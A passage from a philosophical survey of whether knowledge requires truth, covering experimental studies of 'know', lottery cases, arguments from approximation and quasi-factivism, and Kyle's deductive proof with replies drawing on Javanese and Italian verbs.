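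People can answer "How long is it?" more or less precisely. Suppose Drew knows that the foundation is within ten inches of 9,905. What he knows is true, and it may be enough to count as knowing the length for a job with a ten-inch margin, but it isn't enough for a job that has to be right to the inch. This would explain why people ascribed knowledge more readily when the margin was wider, without implying that anyone knew a falsehood.

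Goh and Choo (2022), in *Addressing two recent challenges to the factive account of knowledge*, defend the truth requirement in a similar way. They suggest that some participants took Drew to know that the length is approximately 9,905 inches, and that others took him to know that a length of 9,905 inches will fit. They support the reading about fit by pointing out that participants had rated the figure's adequacy just before they rated his knowledge. That cannot explain the second experiment, in which participants were asked only about knowledge. The reading with "approximately" is a better explanation, particularly because we are told only the number Drew uses, not whether he thinks it is exact.

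Goh and Choo also predict that people would refuse to say that Drew knows the exact length to be 9,905 inches. They are probably right, but they did not run the experiment, and the word "exact" makes this refusal fairly easy to predict. It would be more informative to ask people whether he knows that the foundation is 9,905 inches long.

### What hearers infer from "know"

Linguists have studied on a larger scale whether "know" and similar verbs presuppose what follows them. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser compared twenty verbs and phrases, including five that linguists usually class as factive: "know", "discover", "reveal", "see" and "be annoyed". Participants imagined walking into the kitchen at a party and overhearing a question such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?" They then moved a slider between "no" and "yes" to show whether the speaker was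 certain that Julian dances salsa. If "discover" presupposes what follows it, participants should judge that the speaker is certain, even though she has only asked a question.

"Know" scored near the top and "think" near the bottom, as expected, but Degen and Tonhauser found no gap between the factive verbs and the rest. "Acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which linguists class as factive only in some uses, scored at least as high as "reveal" or "discover". A cut-off at 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1 would have classed "see" as factive and "discover" as non-factive, but there was no good reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.75 or 0.85. When Degen and Tonhauser replaced the slider with a yes-or-no question, the verbs ranked in almost the same order.

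They also ran four experiments on entailment. In some, participants were told that Edward proved that Grace visited her sister, and judged whether it followed that she did. In others, they judged whether it was contradictory to say "Edward heard that Mary is pregnant, but she isn't." Grove and White note in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge in gradient inference* that none of the twenty verbs consistently matched the control sentences, which clearly entail the conclusion.

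The slider measures an inference about the speaker, not how well Sandra knows anything, so these graded results are not evidence for degrees of knowledge. Even the inference may not come in degrees. Degen and Tonhauser point out that a rating of 0.8 might mean that the participant takes the speaker to be fairly committed to Julian's dancing salsa, or that the participant is fairly sure the speaker is fully committed to it.

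Averages can also create degrees that no individual judgment has. Grove and White use the sentence "My uncle is running the race", which can mean that he is competing in it or organising it. If people read this and rate his managerial skills from 1 to 10, half might answer about 2 and half about 8. The average would be 5, which matches neither reading. To test whether something similar happens with factive verbs, they built two families of statistical models. In one, a given use of a verb either supports the inference or does not, and people can be uncertain which. In the other, the inference itself has an intermediate strength.

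Grove and White fitted the models to an earlier set of Degen and Tonhauser's data and to three new sets, one of them a replication. *Experimental paradigms*, a page of notes on the original experiments, describes how each participant judged all twenty verbs, with background facts that varied between participants. The all-or-nothing models fitted better in all four sets. This result does not re-establish a clear-cut class of factive verbs, because the comparison concerns only whether an inference on a particular occasion comes in degrees. A companion page, *An important distinction*, separates that question from the question of whether such a class exists.

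An average would also be misleading for young children. UMD Linguistics (2014) summarises a study by Rachel Dudley and colleagues in which some three-year-olds seemed to understand that "know" presupposes truth and "think" does not, while the others treated both verbs as non-factive.

These experiments don't test the truth axiom directly. A high score for "know" in the party experiment means that people who ask "Does she know that p?" normally take p for granted, which Hazlett never denied. A verb can score high without entailing truth. In *No hard feelings if hard presuppositions project*, Thalmann and Matticchio (2025) found that verbs and adjectives of emotion, such as "be happy", carry a strong presupposition when embedded in other sentences, but that people accept them in stories about mistaken beliefs. For example, a woman who wrongly thinks it is Sunday can be glad that she can stay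 in bed. If "regret" works the same way, it is gradable but only appears factive.

### Lottery tickets and equal odds

People's judgments about lotteries bear more directly on whether knowledge comes in degrees. If knowing that p were just having a high enough credence in p, people should say that someone knows p whenever the odds are good enough, whatever the source of those odds. A lottery ticket is very likely to lose, so on this view people should say that its holder knows it will lose.

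Turri (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, reviews several studies he ran with Ori Friedman, in which 70% to 90% of participants denied that the holder of a typical lottery ticket knows it will lose. In one study, only 9% said that she knew, but 80% said that she was justified in thinking it would lose.

The remaining chance of error also does not explain why participants denied knowledge in lottery cases. Turri and Friedman told one group that a ticket had a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and 20% said the holder knew it had lost. Another group read that a newscaster had announced the winning numbers, with a one-in-ten-million chance that he had misreported them, and 66% said the holder knew. In the two groups, 88% and 90% of participants respectively agreed that there was some chance the ticket was a winner.

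Turri suspected that people distinguish between statistics about a population and information about the particular case. Earlier experiments on legal evidence had suggested this. In one, a taxi destroys a man's roses, and the jurors learn either that 80% of the cabs on the road were Blue Cabs or that the cab caught on video was 80% likely to be a Blue Cab. Participants put the probability at about 80% in both versions, but when the figure described cabs in general, they were less willing to say that the jurors knew a Blue Cab was responsible or that they should rule against the company.

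He then tested the same contrast on 209 people, using a story about a lottery ticket. Janice wants to find out whether her ticket is a loser. In one version, she learns that 99% of all tickets lose. In the other, she analyses the numbers on her own ticket and learns that they are 99% likely to lose. Agreement that she knows her ticket is a loser averaged 3.24 out of 7 with the general statistic and 4.62 with the specific one, on opposite sides of the midpoint. The two groups gave almost the same average estimate of the probability that the ticket would lose, 98.2% and 98.0%.

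Turri also wrote versions in which Janice investigates whether her French beret contains a certain fibre. The averages for these were 4.75 with the general statistic and 5.55 with the specific one, so people were more willing to credit her with knowledge about a beret than about a lottery ticket at much the same odds. He suggests this is partly because people are used to saying "You never know" about lotteries.

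Two ratings helped to predict participants' judgments about knowledge: whether it was true that the ticket was a loser (or that the beret contained the fibre), and whether Janice should say so. Participants' estimates of the probability did not help, which is not very surprising, since most were close to 99% and so varied little. When people who had read the general statistic about tickets rated whether it was true that Janice's ticket was a loser, their average was 3.58, slightly on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, although they thought it 98% likely. They seem to have been reluctant to settle the question on the statistic alone, and Turri suggests that people deny knowledge in such cases because they doubt that the proposition is true.

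These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that "knows" means "has a credence of at least θ". Janice has a figure of 99% for her ticket in both versions, so it is natural to give her a credence of 0.99 in both. She then counts as knowing in both versions if θ is 0.99 or lower, and in neither if it is higher. Requiring certainty would not help either, because 122 of the 127 participants who agreed that Janice knew, about the ticket or the beret, gave the proposition a probability below 100%.

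This problem concerns a single ticket, whereas the lottery paradox arises when an agent combines her beliefs about many tickets. Adding a truth requirement does not solve the single-ticket problem. In the earlier studies, participants typically learned that the ticket was a loser. With odds of ten million to one, its holder had excellent grounds for a credence of 0.9999999 that it was a loser. She therefore met the condition for true confidence, p ∧ B^θ p, at any threshold up to that figure, but only one participant in five said that she knew the ticket was a loser.

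## The case from false but useful approximations

Buckwalter and Turri did not rest their case on people's judgments about Drew and the foundation. In *Knowledge and Truth*, also from 2020, they argue that if knowledge requires truth, people know far less than they think. The argument starts from ordinary measurements. Someone says that it is 75 degrees outside when the temperature is 75.1. A mailbox "two feet from the curb" is really 1.95 feet from it. Even NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses a value of pi that stops after fifteen decimal places. In outline, the argument runs:

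1. People know only what is strictly true.
2. Approximations are not strictly true.
3. So nobody knows an approximation.
4. Much of what we take ourselves to know is approximate.
5. So we do not know much of what we take ourselves to know.

Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting step 1, 2 or 4. Buckwalter and Turri reject step 1. They add that the orthodox view of knowledge may itself be close enough to the truth for its defenders to know it.

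### What "75 degrees" means

Elgin, who has long defended the use of falsehoods in science, holds that a representation is false if it could be true but isn't, which makes approximate truths strictly false. This can make step 2 look like plain logic, but it doesn't settle what people believe when they use round numbers. The usual objection to the argument is that the person with the thermometer believes that it is about 75 degrees, which is true at 75.1 degrees. Similarly, it is true that the American Civil War ended in 1865, and someone can know this without knowing the day.

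Buckwalter and Turri reply that nobody has established how precise such representations are, so the objection is no better supported than their own assumption. Bricker also rejects the truth requirement, but he sides with the objectors here. He notes that if someone says it is 75 degrees outside, replying "Actually, it's 75.1" would be a joke or a nuisance. It would be a fair correction if the speaker had meant exactly 75.

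Goh and Choo use the same distinction against step 4. Most people who rely on an approximation believe that the value is approximately, not exactly, the figure they use. As with Drew, Goh and Choo expect people not to count the exact belief as knowledge. A pupil who says that pi is 3.14 seems to know something, but not if she explains that she means exactly 3.14. If being close to the truth were enough for knowledge, her explanation should make no difference, because 3.14 is equally close to pi either way.

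The argument therefore seems to use "approximation" in two senses. In the first, an approximation is a belief that a quantity has exactly a certain value when it is only near that value. Step 2 is then true, but people have too few such beliefs to support step 4. In the second, an approximation is a belief that the quantity is near that value. People have plenty of these beliefs, and many are true. Littlejohn (2023), in *Knowing the facts, alternative and otherwise*, likewise thinks that arguments from approximation rest on mistakes about the attitudes rational scientists would take to approximate claims and the standards for counting those claims as true. For example, an astronomer who gives the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years does not believe that every further digit is zero.

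Buckwalter and Turri respond to a related proposal, on which "Smith knows that his mailbox is two feet from the street" is false but would be true with "about" added before "two feet". They object that most everyday claims to knowledge would still be false. That is a real problem, but only for someone who thinks the sentence without "about" means exactly two feet.

### Pointing at a target

Bricker thinks some perceptual beliefs are too precise for this reply. In a 2001 experiment by Sheth and Shimojo, participants briefly saw a target on a screen and then used a mouse to point to where it had been. They systematically placed it too close to the centre of their gaze, typically by single degrees of visual angle. Many later experiments have found the same effect, which researchers call foveal bias after the fovea, the part of the retina that serves the centre of vision.

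People rely on such representations when they point at things, reach for them or report where they are. Because of this behaviour, we say that someone believes a cup is *there*. Bricker argues that if foveal bias makes "there" refer to a place slightly to one side of the cup, the belief is false. Yet denying that people know where the things around them are would be drastic scepticism. He doesn't think it is adequate to reply that the person only believes the cup is "about there". A belief has to be precise enough to explain the behaviour it produces, and he finds it unclear how a belief that included the cup's real position could explain why people consistently point to one side of it.

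However, participants could make biased clicks even if their beliefs about the target's location are true. Suppose that a target appears 10 degrees from the centre of gaze and a participant believes it is somewhere between 7 and 11 degrees out. She has to click on a single point, so she chooses the middle, 9 degrees. Her clicks will always fall a degree too close to the centre of gaze, though her belief is true. The bias shows that the region she has in mind is centred away from the target, but not that the target is outside it. Experimenters could test whether it is outside by asking participants to draw the smallest area that they are confident contains the target.

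Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, describe perception in a way that fits this explanation. Someone looking at an object may come to know its approximate height without knowing its exact height. But an approximate belief can also be false. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, imagine someone who judges by eye that a tree is between 90 and 110 inches tall, when it is 120. She can still know that it is between 70 and 130 inches tall, if she believes that too. So Bricker may be right that some beliefs about location are slightly false, but scepticism follows only if people have no weaker, true beliefs. He also concedes that nobody has yet shown how much of our supposed knowledge is slightly false. Foveal bias does not affect objects that people look at directly.

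### Good enough, or close enough

If knowledge doesn't require truth, some other requirement has to keep the false belief that stress causes ulcers from counting as knowledge. Buckwalter and Turri propose adequacy, which a representation can achieve by serving a person's purposes well enough to guide successful action. So 3.14 might count as knowledge of pi in a primary school classroom but not in a laboratory for designing satellite positioning systems. Bricker proposes truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth, with a very high threshold that he does not specify exactly. He suggests that the threshold for simple perceptual beliefs may depend on how accurate a perceptual system has to be to guide movement.

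Bricker compares the two proposals using a story about a walk in the Scottish Highlands. Anna wants to hike from Blair Atholl up Glen Tilt to the Falls of Tarf, which she believes are about 60 miles away but are actually about 12 miles away. She packs for a long trek, follows the valley and recognises the falls when she reaches them, much earlier than she expected. Her belief about the distance guided her successfully, so it is adequate for its purpose, but it is far from true. Few people would say she knew the falls were 60 miles up the glen, and Bricker concludes that closeness to the truth is the better replacement.

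One might object that Anna was guided by her true belief that the falls were somewhere up the glen. Bricker replies that the distance mattered too, because Anna would not have brought enough supplies if she had thought the falls were 500 yards away. But she also believed, correctly, that they were many miles away, which is enough to explain the supplies.

The story is less damaging to Buckwalter and Turri than it first appears, because they say that people can know *approximately true* propositions that are adequate for their purposes, and 60 miles is not approximately 12. Their view therefore also needs a standard of closeness, and they have the same difficulty as Bricker in saying how close is close enough.

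They also hold that, other things being equal, a person knows something better the more accurately she represents it. Knowledge would then be non-factive and come in degrees of accuracy rather than confidence. If a thermometer reads 75, for example, "It is exactly 75 degrees" is probably very close to the truth but almost certainly false, so it would meet a threshold for closeness to the truth but not one for credence.

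### Knowing contradictions

Shaffer argues that quasi-factivism would allow people to know contradictions. Joe carefully measures a quantity and gets 5.6 units, when the real value is 5.600000000001. If approximate truth is enough, he knows that the value is 5.6. But he also understands that his result is only approximate, and so he knows that the value is not 5.6. Baumann (2021), in *True Knowledge*, sets out the argument in steps. With p as the false approximation, they are:

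1. Joe knows that p.
2. Joe knows that p is false.
3. So Joe knows that not-p.
4. So Joe knows that p and not-p.

The last step uses closure under conjunction, the principle that whoever knows two things also knows their conjunction. In classical logic every proposition follows from a contradiction, so Joe could then deduce, and thereby know, anything.

Baumann considers two ways out. One is to accept that some contradictions are true and adopt a logic in which they do not imply everything. But philosophers who defend true contradictions have special cases in mind, such as "This sentence is false", and would hardly extend the idea to "The speed of light is 300,000 kilometres per second and it is not 300,000 kilometres per second". Shaffer (2022), in *Further Reflections on Quasi-Factivism*, adds an objection from probability. Suppose that knowing something requires evidence that makes it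 at least 92% probable. Joe could then know both p and not-p only if each were at least 92% probable on his evidence. But the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so if p is 93% probable, not-p is only 7% probable.

The same arithmetic raises a difficulty about step 1. If Joe is nearly sure that the value is not exactly 5.6, then p is very improbable on his evidence, and it is hard to see how he could justifiably believe it. A quasi-factivist could reply that p only has to be probably close to the truth. But this is almost the same as saying that what Joe knows is the true proposition that the value is about 5.6.

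Baumann's other way out is to distinguish knowledge of strict truths from knowledge of approximations. Joe has approximate knowledge that p and strict knowledge that not-p, and closure does not combine knowledge of different kinds. Someone could then say without absurdity that she knows "in an approximative way" that light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second, though strictly it doesn't. Baumann suspects that this distinction is ad hoc, since nothing would prevent philosophers from calling lucky guesses a third kind of knowledge. Shaffer agrees, and prefers to speak of useful "knowledge-like states" that fall short of knowledge. Either way, the truth axiom holds for strict knowledge, as it does for the factive sense of *sapere*.

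A quasi-factivist could also reject step 4. "p and not-p" is not close to the truth, so by her own standard nobody can know it. Small errors can add up even without a contradiction. If a carpenter takes each of fifty planks to be 10 centimetres wide when each is 10.1, he is nearly right about every plank, but together they are 5 centimetres wider than he thinks. Shaffer assumes that even approximate knowledge must obey closure. Giving up closure would be a serious drawback, because people constantly combine things they know and would have to check each time that the errors had not grown too large.

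Bricker mentions that one could allow knowledge of falsehoods only where people cannot inspect the slightly false content for themselves. This restriction would exclude Joe, who can read his own result, but it would also exclude Drew and most of the examples that Buckwalter and Turri rely on.

Another of Shaffer's examples does not require Joe to know that his results are approximate. Suppose the real value is 5.6 and his two measurements give 5.59 and 5.61. The results are equally close to the truth, so if closeness is enough for knowledge, he can know both, though each excludes the other. The same problem arises if two people make one measurement each. Both would know the value, and each could correctly say that the other was wrong. This is as odd as Hannon's example, in which two people each know that Jess is in a different place.

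Shaffer also appeals to safety, the condition that a person who knows p could not easily have believed p falsely. Someone who actually believes p falsely fails this condition. Baumann gives this argument less weight, because safety is controversial for other reasons. A quasi-factivist could also reformulate safety to exclude only beliefs that might easily have been badly wrong.

### The tesseract

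In 2020, Nenad Popovic argued against the truth requirement using a case that does not involve approximation. He imagines that our world lies within a four-dimensional space and that people can perceive only three dimensions. A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, intersects our space so that it looks and behaves exactly like a cube. Tom, who has excellent eyesight, believes the object is a cube, and several geometry experts agree with him. Popovic thinks Tom knows it is a cube, although it is not. He adds that if scientists discovered that most physical objects were four-dimensional, hardly anyone would conclude that people had known nothing about them.

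Goh and Choo suspect that the word "see" causes the first intuition. Popovic says that Tom sees a cube, and people normally take "She sees an apple" to imply that there is an apple. If Tom only has an experience as of a cube, he is like someone looking at a perfect imitation apple. Her eyes may be working properly, but she does not know that there is an apple in front of her.

They also deny that the scientists' discovery would make most ordinary beliefs false. Being three-dimensional is part of being a cube but not part of being a tree. People who believed there was a tree in the garden would have been right all along, and wrong only about geometrical shapes. This seems a good answer, and it resembles the reply about temperature, since in both cases the ordinary belief is less specific than the argument requires.

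### Fifty-three people in a room

A false belief might also play part of the role of knowledge without being knowledge, by giving someone grounds for a conclusion that she does know. In an example from Ted Warfield, a woman counts 53 people in a room and concludes that there are fewer than 100. She has miscounted, and there are 52. Most people would still say that she knows there are fewer than 100. The example suggests that a false belief can support further knowledge, which is one of the main things knowledge is for. It does not conflict with the truth axiom, because her conclusion is true.

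Philosophers have reconstructed her reasoning in different ways:

| Account | What her conclusion rests on |
|---|---|
| Knowledge from falsehood | There are 53 people in the room. (False) |
| Approximate belief | There are approximately 53 people in the room. (True) |
| Hofmann and Kohl | My count came to 53. My counts in this sort of situation are accurate to within about five. (Both true) |

Hofmann and Kohl argue that the last account avoids a problem for the first. In many Gettier cases, a person reasons from a justified but false premise to a true conclusion and does not know the conclusion. If the woman's conclusion depends on a false premise, her case needs to differ from those cases in some way, and it is not easy to say how. On their account, she may also believe that there are exactly 53 people, but her knowledge doesn't depend on that belief, so she has knowledge despite a falsehood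 rather than from one.

Hofmann and Kohl treat an example of Peter Klein's in a similar way. Virginia's parents tell her that Santa Claus will put presents under the tree on Christmas Eve, and she concludes that there will be presents there in the morning. Hofmann and Kohl suggest that she also knows there were presents in previous years, which is good evidence whether or not Santa exists.

They criticize the approximate-belief account because it is unclear whether people have these approximate beliefs. The same doubt applies to the beliefs about margins of error that their own account requires. A child who counts the people in a room may never have thought about how accurate her counting is, and on their account she would not know that there are fewer than 100. Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, argues that in the cases he examines, the person has a belief close to the false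 one, but this belief need only be dispositional and may not be consciously in mind. If so, these examples do not show that false beliefs can take the place of knowledge.

### Scientific theories

A suitable true belief is harder to find when the approximation is a whole theory. Alexander Bird holds that science makes progress when scientists accumulate knowledge. But the atomic models of Dalton, Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr were all false, and each was an advance on the one before. Bird answers that scientists can know that a theory is approximately true to a certain degree, and that this claim about the theory may be strictly true even though the theory is not.

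Dellsén and Norton object in *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem* that scientists hardly ever know anything of this sort. Scientists would need a scale of approximate truth fine enough to distinguish Rutherford's model from Bohr's, and they would have to place each model correctly on it and believe the result on good enough grounds. Dellsén and Norton accept that this may happen when scientists narrow down a number such as the speed of light. But the move from Thomson's electrons in a positively charged substance to Rutherford's small, dense nucleus did not improve the estimate of a number.

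Bird could say instead that scientists know each theory to be closer to the truth than its predecessor. Dellsén and Norton reply that a theory can be better than its predecessor and still be very inaccurate, so scientists can't use this comparison to decide whether to rely on the new theory. Counting approximately true theories as known wouldn't help much either. Bohr knew that his model could not be fully true, and Dellsén and Norton doubt that it was close enough to the truth to count as knowledge by any reasonable standard.

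These objections limit Goh and Choo's defence of the truth requirement. Goh and Choo say that physics provides knowledge because people correctly believe that its best theories are approximately true. That may be so, but such a vague belief does not explain what physicists gained by moving from one false theory to a better one. Still, one could keep the truth requirement and deny instead that scientific progress requires knowledge. Ilkka Niiniluoto, for example, thinks that science progresses as its theories come closer to the truth, whether or not scientists know how close they are.

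### Knowledge as a state of mind

Timothy Williamson and others hold that knowledge is a mental state in its own right, like belief or desire, and not a belief that meets further conditions. Because only truths can be known, this view has a strange consequence. When Abraham Lincoln died at 7:22 on the morning of 15 April 1865, people all over the world stopped knowing that he was president, though nothing had changed in their heads. If knowledge is a mental state, a distant event they had not heard about instantly changed their mental states.

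It also becomes less clear how knowledge could explain behaviour. Williamson argues that a burglar who knows there is a diamond in a house will search for longer than one who merely believes it. But if someone secretly removes the diamond, the first burglar no longer knows it is there, yet he goes on searching as before.

Philosophers usually blame the truth requirement for this, but Bricker (2023), in *Knowledge as a (Non-factive) Mental State*, tries three replacements for that requirement and finds that none solves the problem. Requiring only closeness to the truth does not change the Lincoln case, since a dead man is not approximately president. Requiring adequacy for a purpose does somewhat better. A settler in an isolated town could go on knowing that Lincoln was president until the news arrived, because the belief still served him well enough in political talk with his neighbours.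 But if someone changes the code for an office door, an employee at home immediately stops knowing the code, because the one she remembers will no longer get her in.

The third replacement comes from the sociology of knowledge, where knowledge is whatever a community accepts as knowledge. Bricker imagines that settlers hear of Lincoln's death at a town meeting while one woman is at home with pneumonia. The others stop believing that Lincoln is president, so the community no longer accepts it, and the woman stops knowing it although she has heard nothing. All three replacements still make knowledge depend on something outside the person.

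## A deductive proof that knowledge requires truth

In *Proof That Knowledge Entails Truth*, Kyle derives the truth requirement from three premises, two of them about knowing whether something is so. He does not rely on how people use "know" or on judgments about particular cases. He thinks that someone who has not yet decided whether people can know falsehoods could accept all three premises.

### The derivation

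The premises apply to every person S and every proposition p. In symbols, Kw p means "S knows whether or not p". (Kyle labels the first two premises TW and WT.)

| Name | Premise | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Any Answer | If S knows that p, then S knows whether or not p. | K p → Kw p |
| True Answer | If p is false and S knows whether or not p, then S knows that not-p. | (¬p ∧ Kw p) → K ¬p |
| Consistency | If S knows that p, then S does not know that not-p. | K p → ¬K ¬p |

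It seems impossible to know that Biden won an election without knowing whether he won. And if Trump lost, nobody could know whether he won without knowing that he didn't.

Now suppose that the traveller knew her train would leave at 9:10, although it left at 9:40. The proof derives a contradiction:

1. The train does not leave at 9:10, and she knows that it does. (Supposition)
2. She knows whether or not it leaves at 9:10. (From 1, by Any Answer)
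3. She knows that it does not leave at 9:10. (From 1 and 2, by True Answer)
4. She does not know that it does not leave at 9:10. (From 1, by Consistency)

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is false. The same steps work for any person and any falsehood. Any Answer and True Answer together imply that anyone who knows a falsehood also knows its negation, which Consistency rules out.

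An invented verb from linguistics shows that the proof needs Consistency. Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *An Explanation of the Veridical Uniformity Universal*, defines "knopinion" so that a person knopinions that p if she has a correct opinion about p, whether she believes p or its negation. Someone who rightly thinks that Maria lost a race therefore knopinions that Maria won it. The verb satisfies Any Answer and True Answer but not Consistency, because whoever knopinions that Maria won also knopinions that she did not. One of those two claims must be false, so people can knopinion falsehoods.

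Kyle's proof also needs classical logic, because the contradiction shows only that what someone knows is not false, and Kyle concludes from this that it is true. Intuitionists do not accept that step in general, because they hold that asserting a statement requires a proof of it. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) adopts the weaker principle K A → ¬¬A, which still rules out knowing a falsehood. It rejects K A → A on the grounds that someone can know that a proof of A exists without being able to produce it.

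### Support for Consistency

The obvious reason to accept Consistency is that p and not-p cannot both be true. Kyle can't use this reason, since it assumes that knowledge requires truth, so he offers several others.

One is that knowing something requires believing it outright, which he takes to mean being sure of it. The traveller may have some confidence in two departure times, but it is hard to see how she could be sure that the train leaves at 9:10 and also sure that it doesn't. Some philosophers who think people can believe contradictory things could still accept the weaker principle that nobody knows p while believing not-p, which is enough for Consistency.

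Consistency also follows if knowledge requires justification and nobody can have justification both for believing p and for believing not-p. Kyle considers an objection based on a fair lottery with very many tickets and one winner. You seem to have justification for believing of each ticket that it will lose. If justification for separate beliefs always carried over to their conjunction, you would have justification for believing that every ticket will lose. But you know that one will win, so you also have justification for believing that not every ticket will lose. Kyle replies that using the same principle once more would justify belief in an explicit contradiction, which most philosophers take as a reason to reject the principle, and the objection fails without it.

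Kyle argues from closure that someone who knew both p and not-p could deduce anything from them, and so would be in a position to know that she is a boiled carrot. He admits that closure for several premises is controversial, but thinks it is enough that competent deduction from known premises always yields at least a justified belief. She could then be justified in believing that she is a boiled carrot, which is hardly more acceptable.

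These arguments might fail for a person whose beliefs are divided into fragments that guide her in different situations. A shopkeeper might rely on one closing time when talking to customers and on another when planning her evening. Kyle argues that Consistency holds at least within each fragment. The derivation above then applies within each fragment and shows that whatever she knows there is true. Since two truths can't contradict each other, knowledge in one fragment can't contradict knowledge in another. This argument relies on Any Answer and True Answer, so someone who rejects either premise can reject the argument.

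Some quasi-factivists may have to reject Consistency. If Shaffer is right about Joe, who measures a value as 5.6 units and realises that this is only approximate, their view implies that he knows both that the value is 5.6 and that it isn't. Kyle notes that Buckwalter and Turri's view has this consequence. But Joe is a special case. Drew, the engineer who takes a foundation to be 9,905 inches long when it is 9,910, has no belief that it *isn't* that length. A quasi-factivist who says that Drew knows it is 9,905 inches long can keep Consistency in his case, but has to reject Any Answer or True Answer.

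### Support for the premises about knowing whether

Any Answer follows from the usual definition of knowing whether as knowing either answer. Kyle also appeals to Richard Zuber and Paul Egré's generalisation that when a verb can take both "that" and "whether or not", the "whether" sentence is weaker. For example, if Lola predicted that it would rain, she predicted whether or not it would rain. Kyle makes an exception for verbs whose meaning contains a hidden negation. If English had a verb that meant "never said", a person could "never-say" that it rained and still have said whether it did.

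Someone might object that knowing whether or not p requires a view about not-p, which a person who knows p may lack. Kyle answers with the example of an ornithologist who knows that a bird is a canary and has never considered the absurd idea that it is an ostrich. Surely she knows whether it is a canary or an ostrich. The objector could reply that in knowing it is a canary, she automatically knows that it isn't an ostrich. But by the same reasoning, anyone who knows p automatically has a view about not-p, so the objection fails.

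Kyle supports True Answer with a different definition, taken from David Lewis, on which knowing whether or not p is knowing whichever of p and not-p is true. He adds that knowing who, when or where generally requires knowing a correct answer, and that "whether" is one more case of this. His last argument is about perception. If a door is unlocked and Ann sees whether or not it is locked, she sees that it is not. Seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it, so True Answer holds when people know by sight. Kyle argues that if True Answer had any exceptions, some of them would be cases of knowing by sight.

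The two definitions are equivalent if knowledge requires truth, but they can differ if it does not. Kyle avoids assuming that they are equivalent by taking one condition from each. Knowing either answer is *sufficient* for knowing whether, and knowing the true answer is *necessary* for it. These conditions are consistent, but someone who thinks that people can know falsehoods has a reason to doubt that one notion of knowing whether meets both. If the traveller knows, falsely, that her train leaves at 9:10, she knows an answer to whether it does, but not the true one.

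### Haziza's reply

Haziza accepts the proof as sound but argues that the only support for True Answer is how people use words, which is evidence Kyle wanted to avoid relying on. He reads True Answer as the claim that "know" is factive when followed by a question, and the proof as showing that it must then also be factive when followed by a that-clause.

Hazlett does not think any of Kyle's three arguments gives an opponent a reason to accept this claim. The appeal to Lewis's definition restates True Answer, and the appeal to "who", "when" and "where" extends it to more questions. The argument from perception makes the same assumption about "see". Kyle says that similar arguments work for "remember", "discover" and "realize", but Hazlett doubts that "remember" and "realize" require truth either.

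Kyle had pointed out that an opponent could give up any of the three premises, but saw no good reason to reject True Answer in particular. Haziza finds a reason in Hazlett's own examples. Hazlett takes it to be literally true that everyone once knew that stress caused ulcers. He should then be equally willing to say that everyone knew *whether* stress caused ulcers, because they knew that it did.

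Haziza thinks the real evidence for True Answer is that some remarks sound contradictory, such as saying of an unlocked door that Ann knows whether it is locked but doesn't know that it isn't. He considers this about as good as the familiar evidence that "She knows that p, but p is false" sounds contradictory. The two do seem to be the same kind of evidence, though the new examples may be harder for Hazlett to explain. "Everyone knew whether stress caused ulcers" sounds much less natural than the original sentence with "knew that", which suggests that speakers who tolerate "knew that" for a mistaken belief don't tolerate "knew whether" for one.

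One of Haziza's examples suggests another possible reply to Kyle. He says that "tell" requires truth with questions but not with that-clauses, so a detective who tells Ann whether Bob was guilty must tell her the truth, but a detective can tell her that Bob was guilty even if Bob wasn't. Haziza also says that Any Answer holds for every verb of this sort, but these two claims conflict. Suppose the detective tells Ann only that Bob was guilty, and this is false. By Any Answer, he has told her whether Bob was guilty. By True Answer, he has therefore told her that Bob was not guilty, which he hasn't. It is more natural to say that he has not told her whether Bob was guilty. If so, Any Answer fails for "tell", and a critic of Kyle could say that it fails for "know" too.

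### Verbs that require truth only with questions

Javanese may have a verb for which Any Answer fails in this way. *Veridicality mismatches in Javanese* (Bondarenko 2023) examines *ngêrti*, usually translated as "know". A speaker who has not heard the result of a race can say that Djoko *ngêrti* that Esti won and Budi *ngêrti* that she did not, and add that one of the boys is wrong. But the speaker cannot say that both boys *ngêrti* whether Esti won and that one of them is wrong, so the verb requires the true answer when it takes a question.

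If *ngêrti* works like this, whichever boy is wrong satisfies the condition for "knows that" but not the one for "knows whether", so True Answer holds for the verb and Any Answer does not. This also counts against the generalisation from Zuber and Egré that Kyle uses to support Any Answer.

The evidence is limited because all the judgments come from one speaker. *Ngêrti* also doesn't simply mean "think". Once people have accepted that Esti ate the cake, a speaker can use "think", but not *ngêrti*, to say that Djoko believes she didn't. Bondarenko suggests that the verb itself describes a state of thinking and that a separate, unpronounced element selects the true answer when a question follows. A defender of Kyle could therefore reply that *ngêrti* with a that-clause doesn't describe knowledge.

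Most verbs are uniform, meaning that they require truth with both kinds of clause or with neither. Steinert-Threlkeld trained artificial neural networks on the meanings of real and invented verbs and found that they learned the uniform ones more easily. This might explain why languages favour such verbs, but it would not make exceptions impossible, and Kyle's premises are supposed to be necessary truths.

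The Italian verb *sapere* raises a similar problem for another of Kyle's claims. He argues that the proof also threatens the view that "know" has two senses, because anyone who believes in a non-factive sense must say which premise fails for it. Colonna Dahlman observes that a question after *sapere* forces the factive sense, so someone who *sa*, in the non-factive sense, that Laura lives in Sweden does not thereby count as knowing whether she does. The premise that fails is therefore Any Answer, which does not hold when the verb changes sense between the two clauses.

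### The premises and high confidence

The threshold operator B^θ does not require truth, so at least one of the premises must fail for it. Which one fails depends on how we translate "knows whether" for B^θ. Suppose first that an agent has settled whether p if she has credence of at least θ in p or in ¬p, that is, if B^θ p or B^θ ¬p.

Any Answer then holds automatically. With θ above one half, Consistency holds too, because credences in p and not-p add to 1 and so cannot both exceed one half. But True Answer fails. At a threshold of 0.9, the traveller has settled whether her train leaves at 9:10, because her credence that it does is 0.95. In fact the train does not leave at 9:10, so her credence in the true answer is only 0.05.

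If θ is one half or less, Consistency can also fail. An agent with credence 0.5 in each answer satisfies both B^0.5 p and B^0.5 ¬p. At such low thresholds everyone has settled every question, because either p or ¬p always has credence of at least one half.

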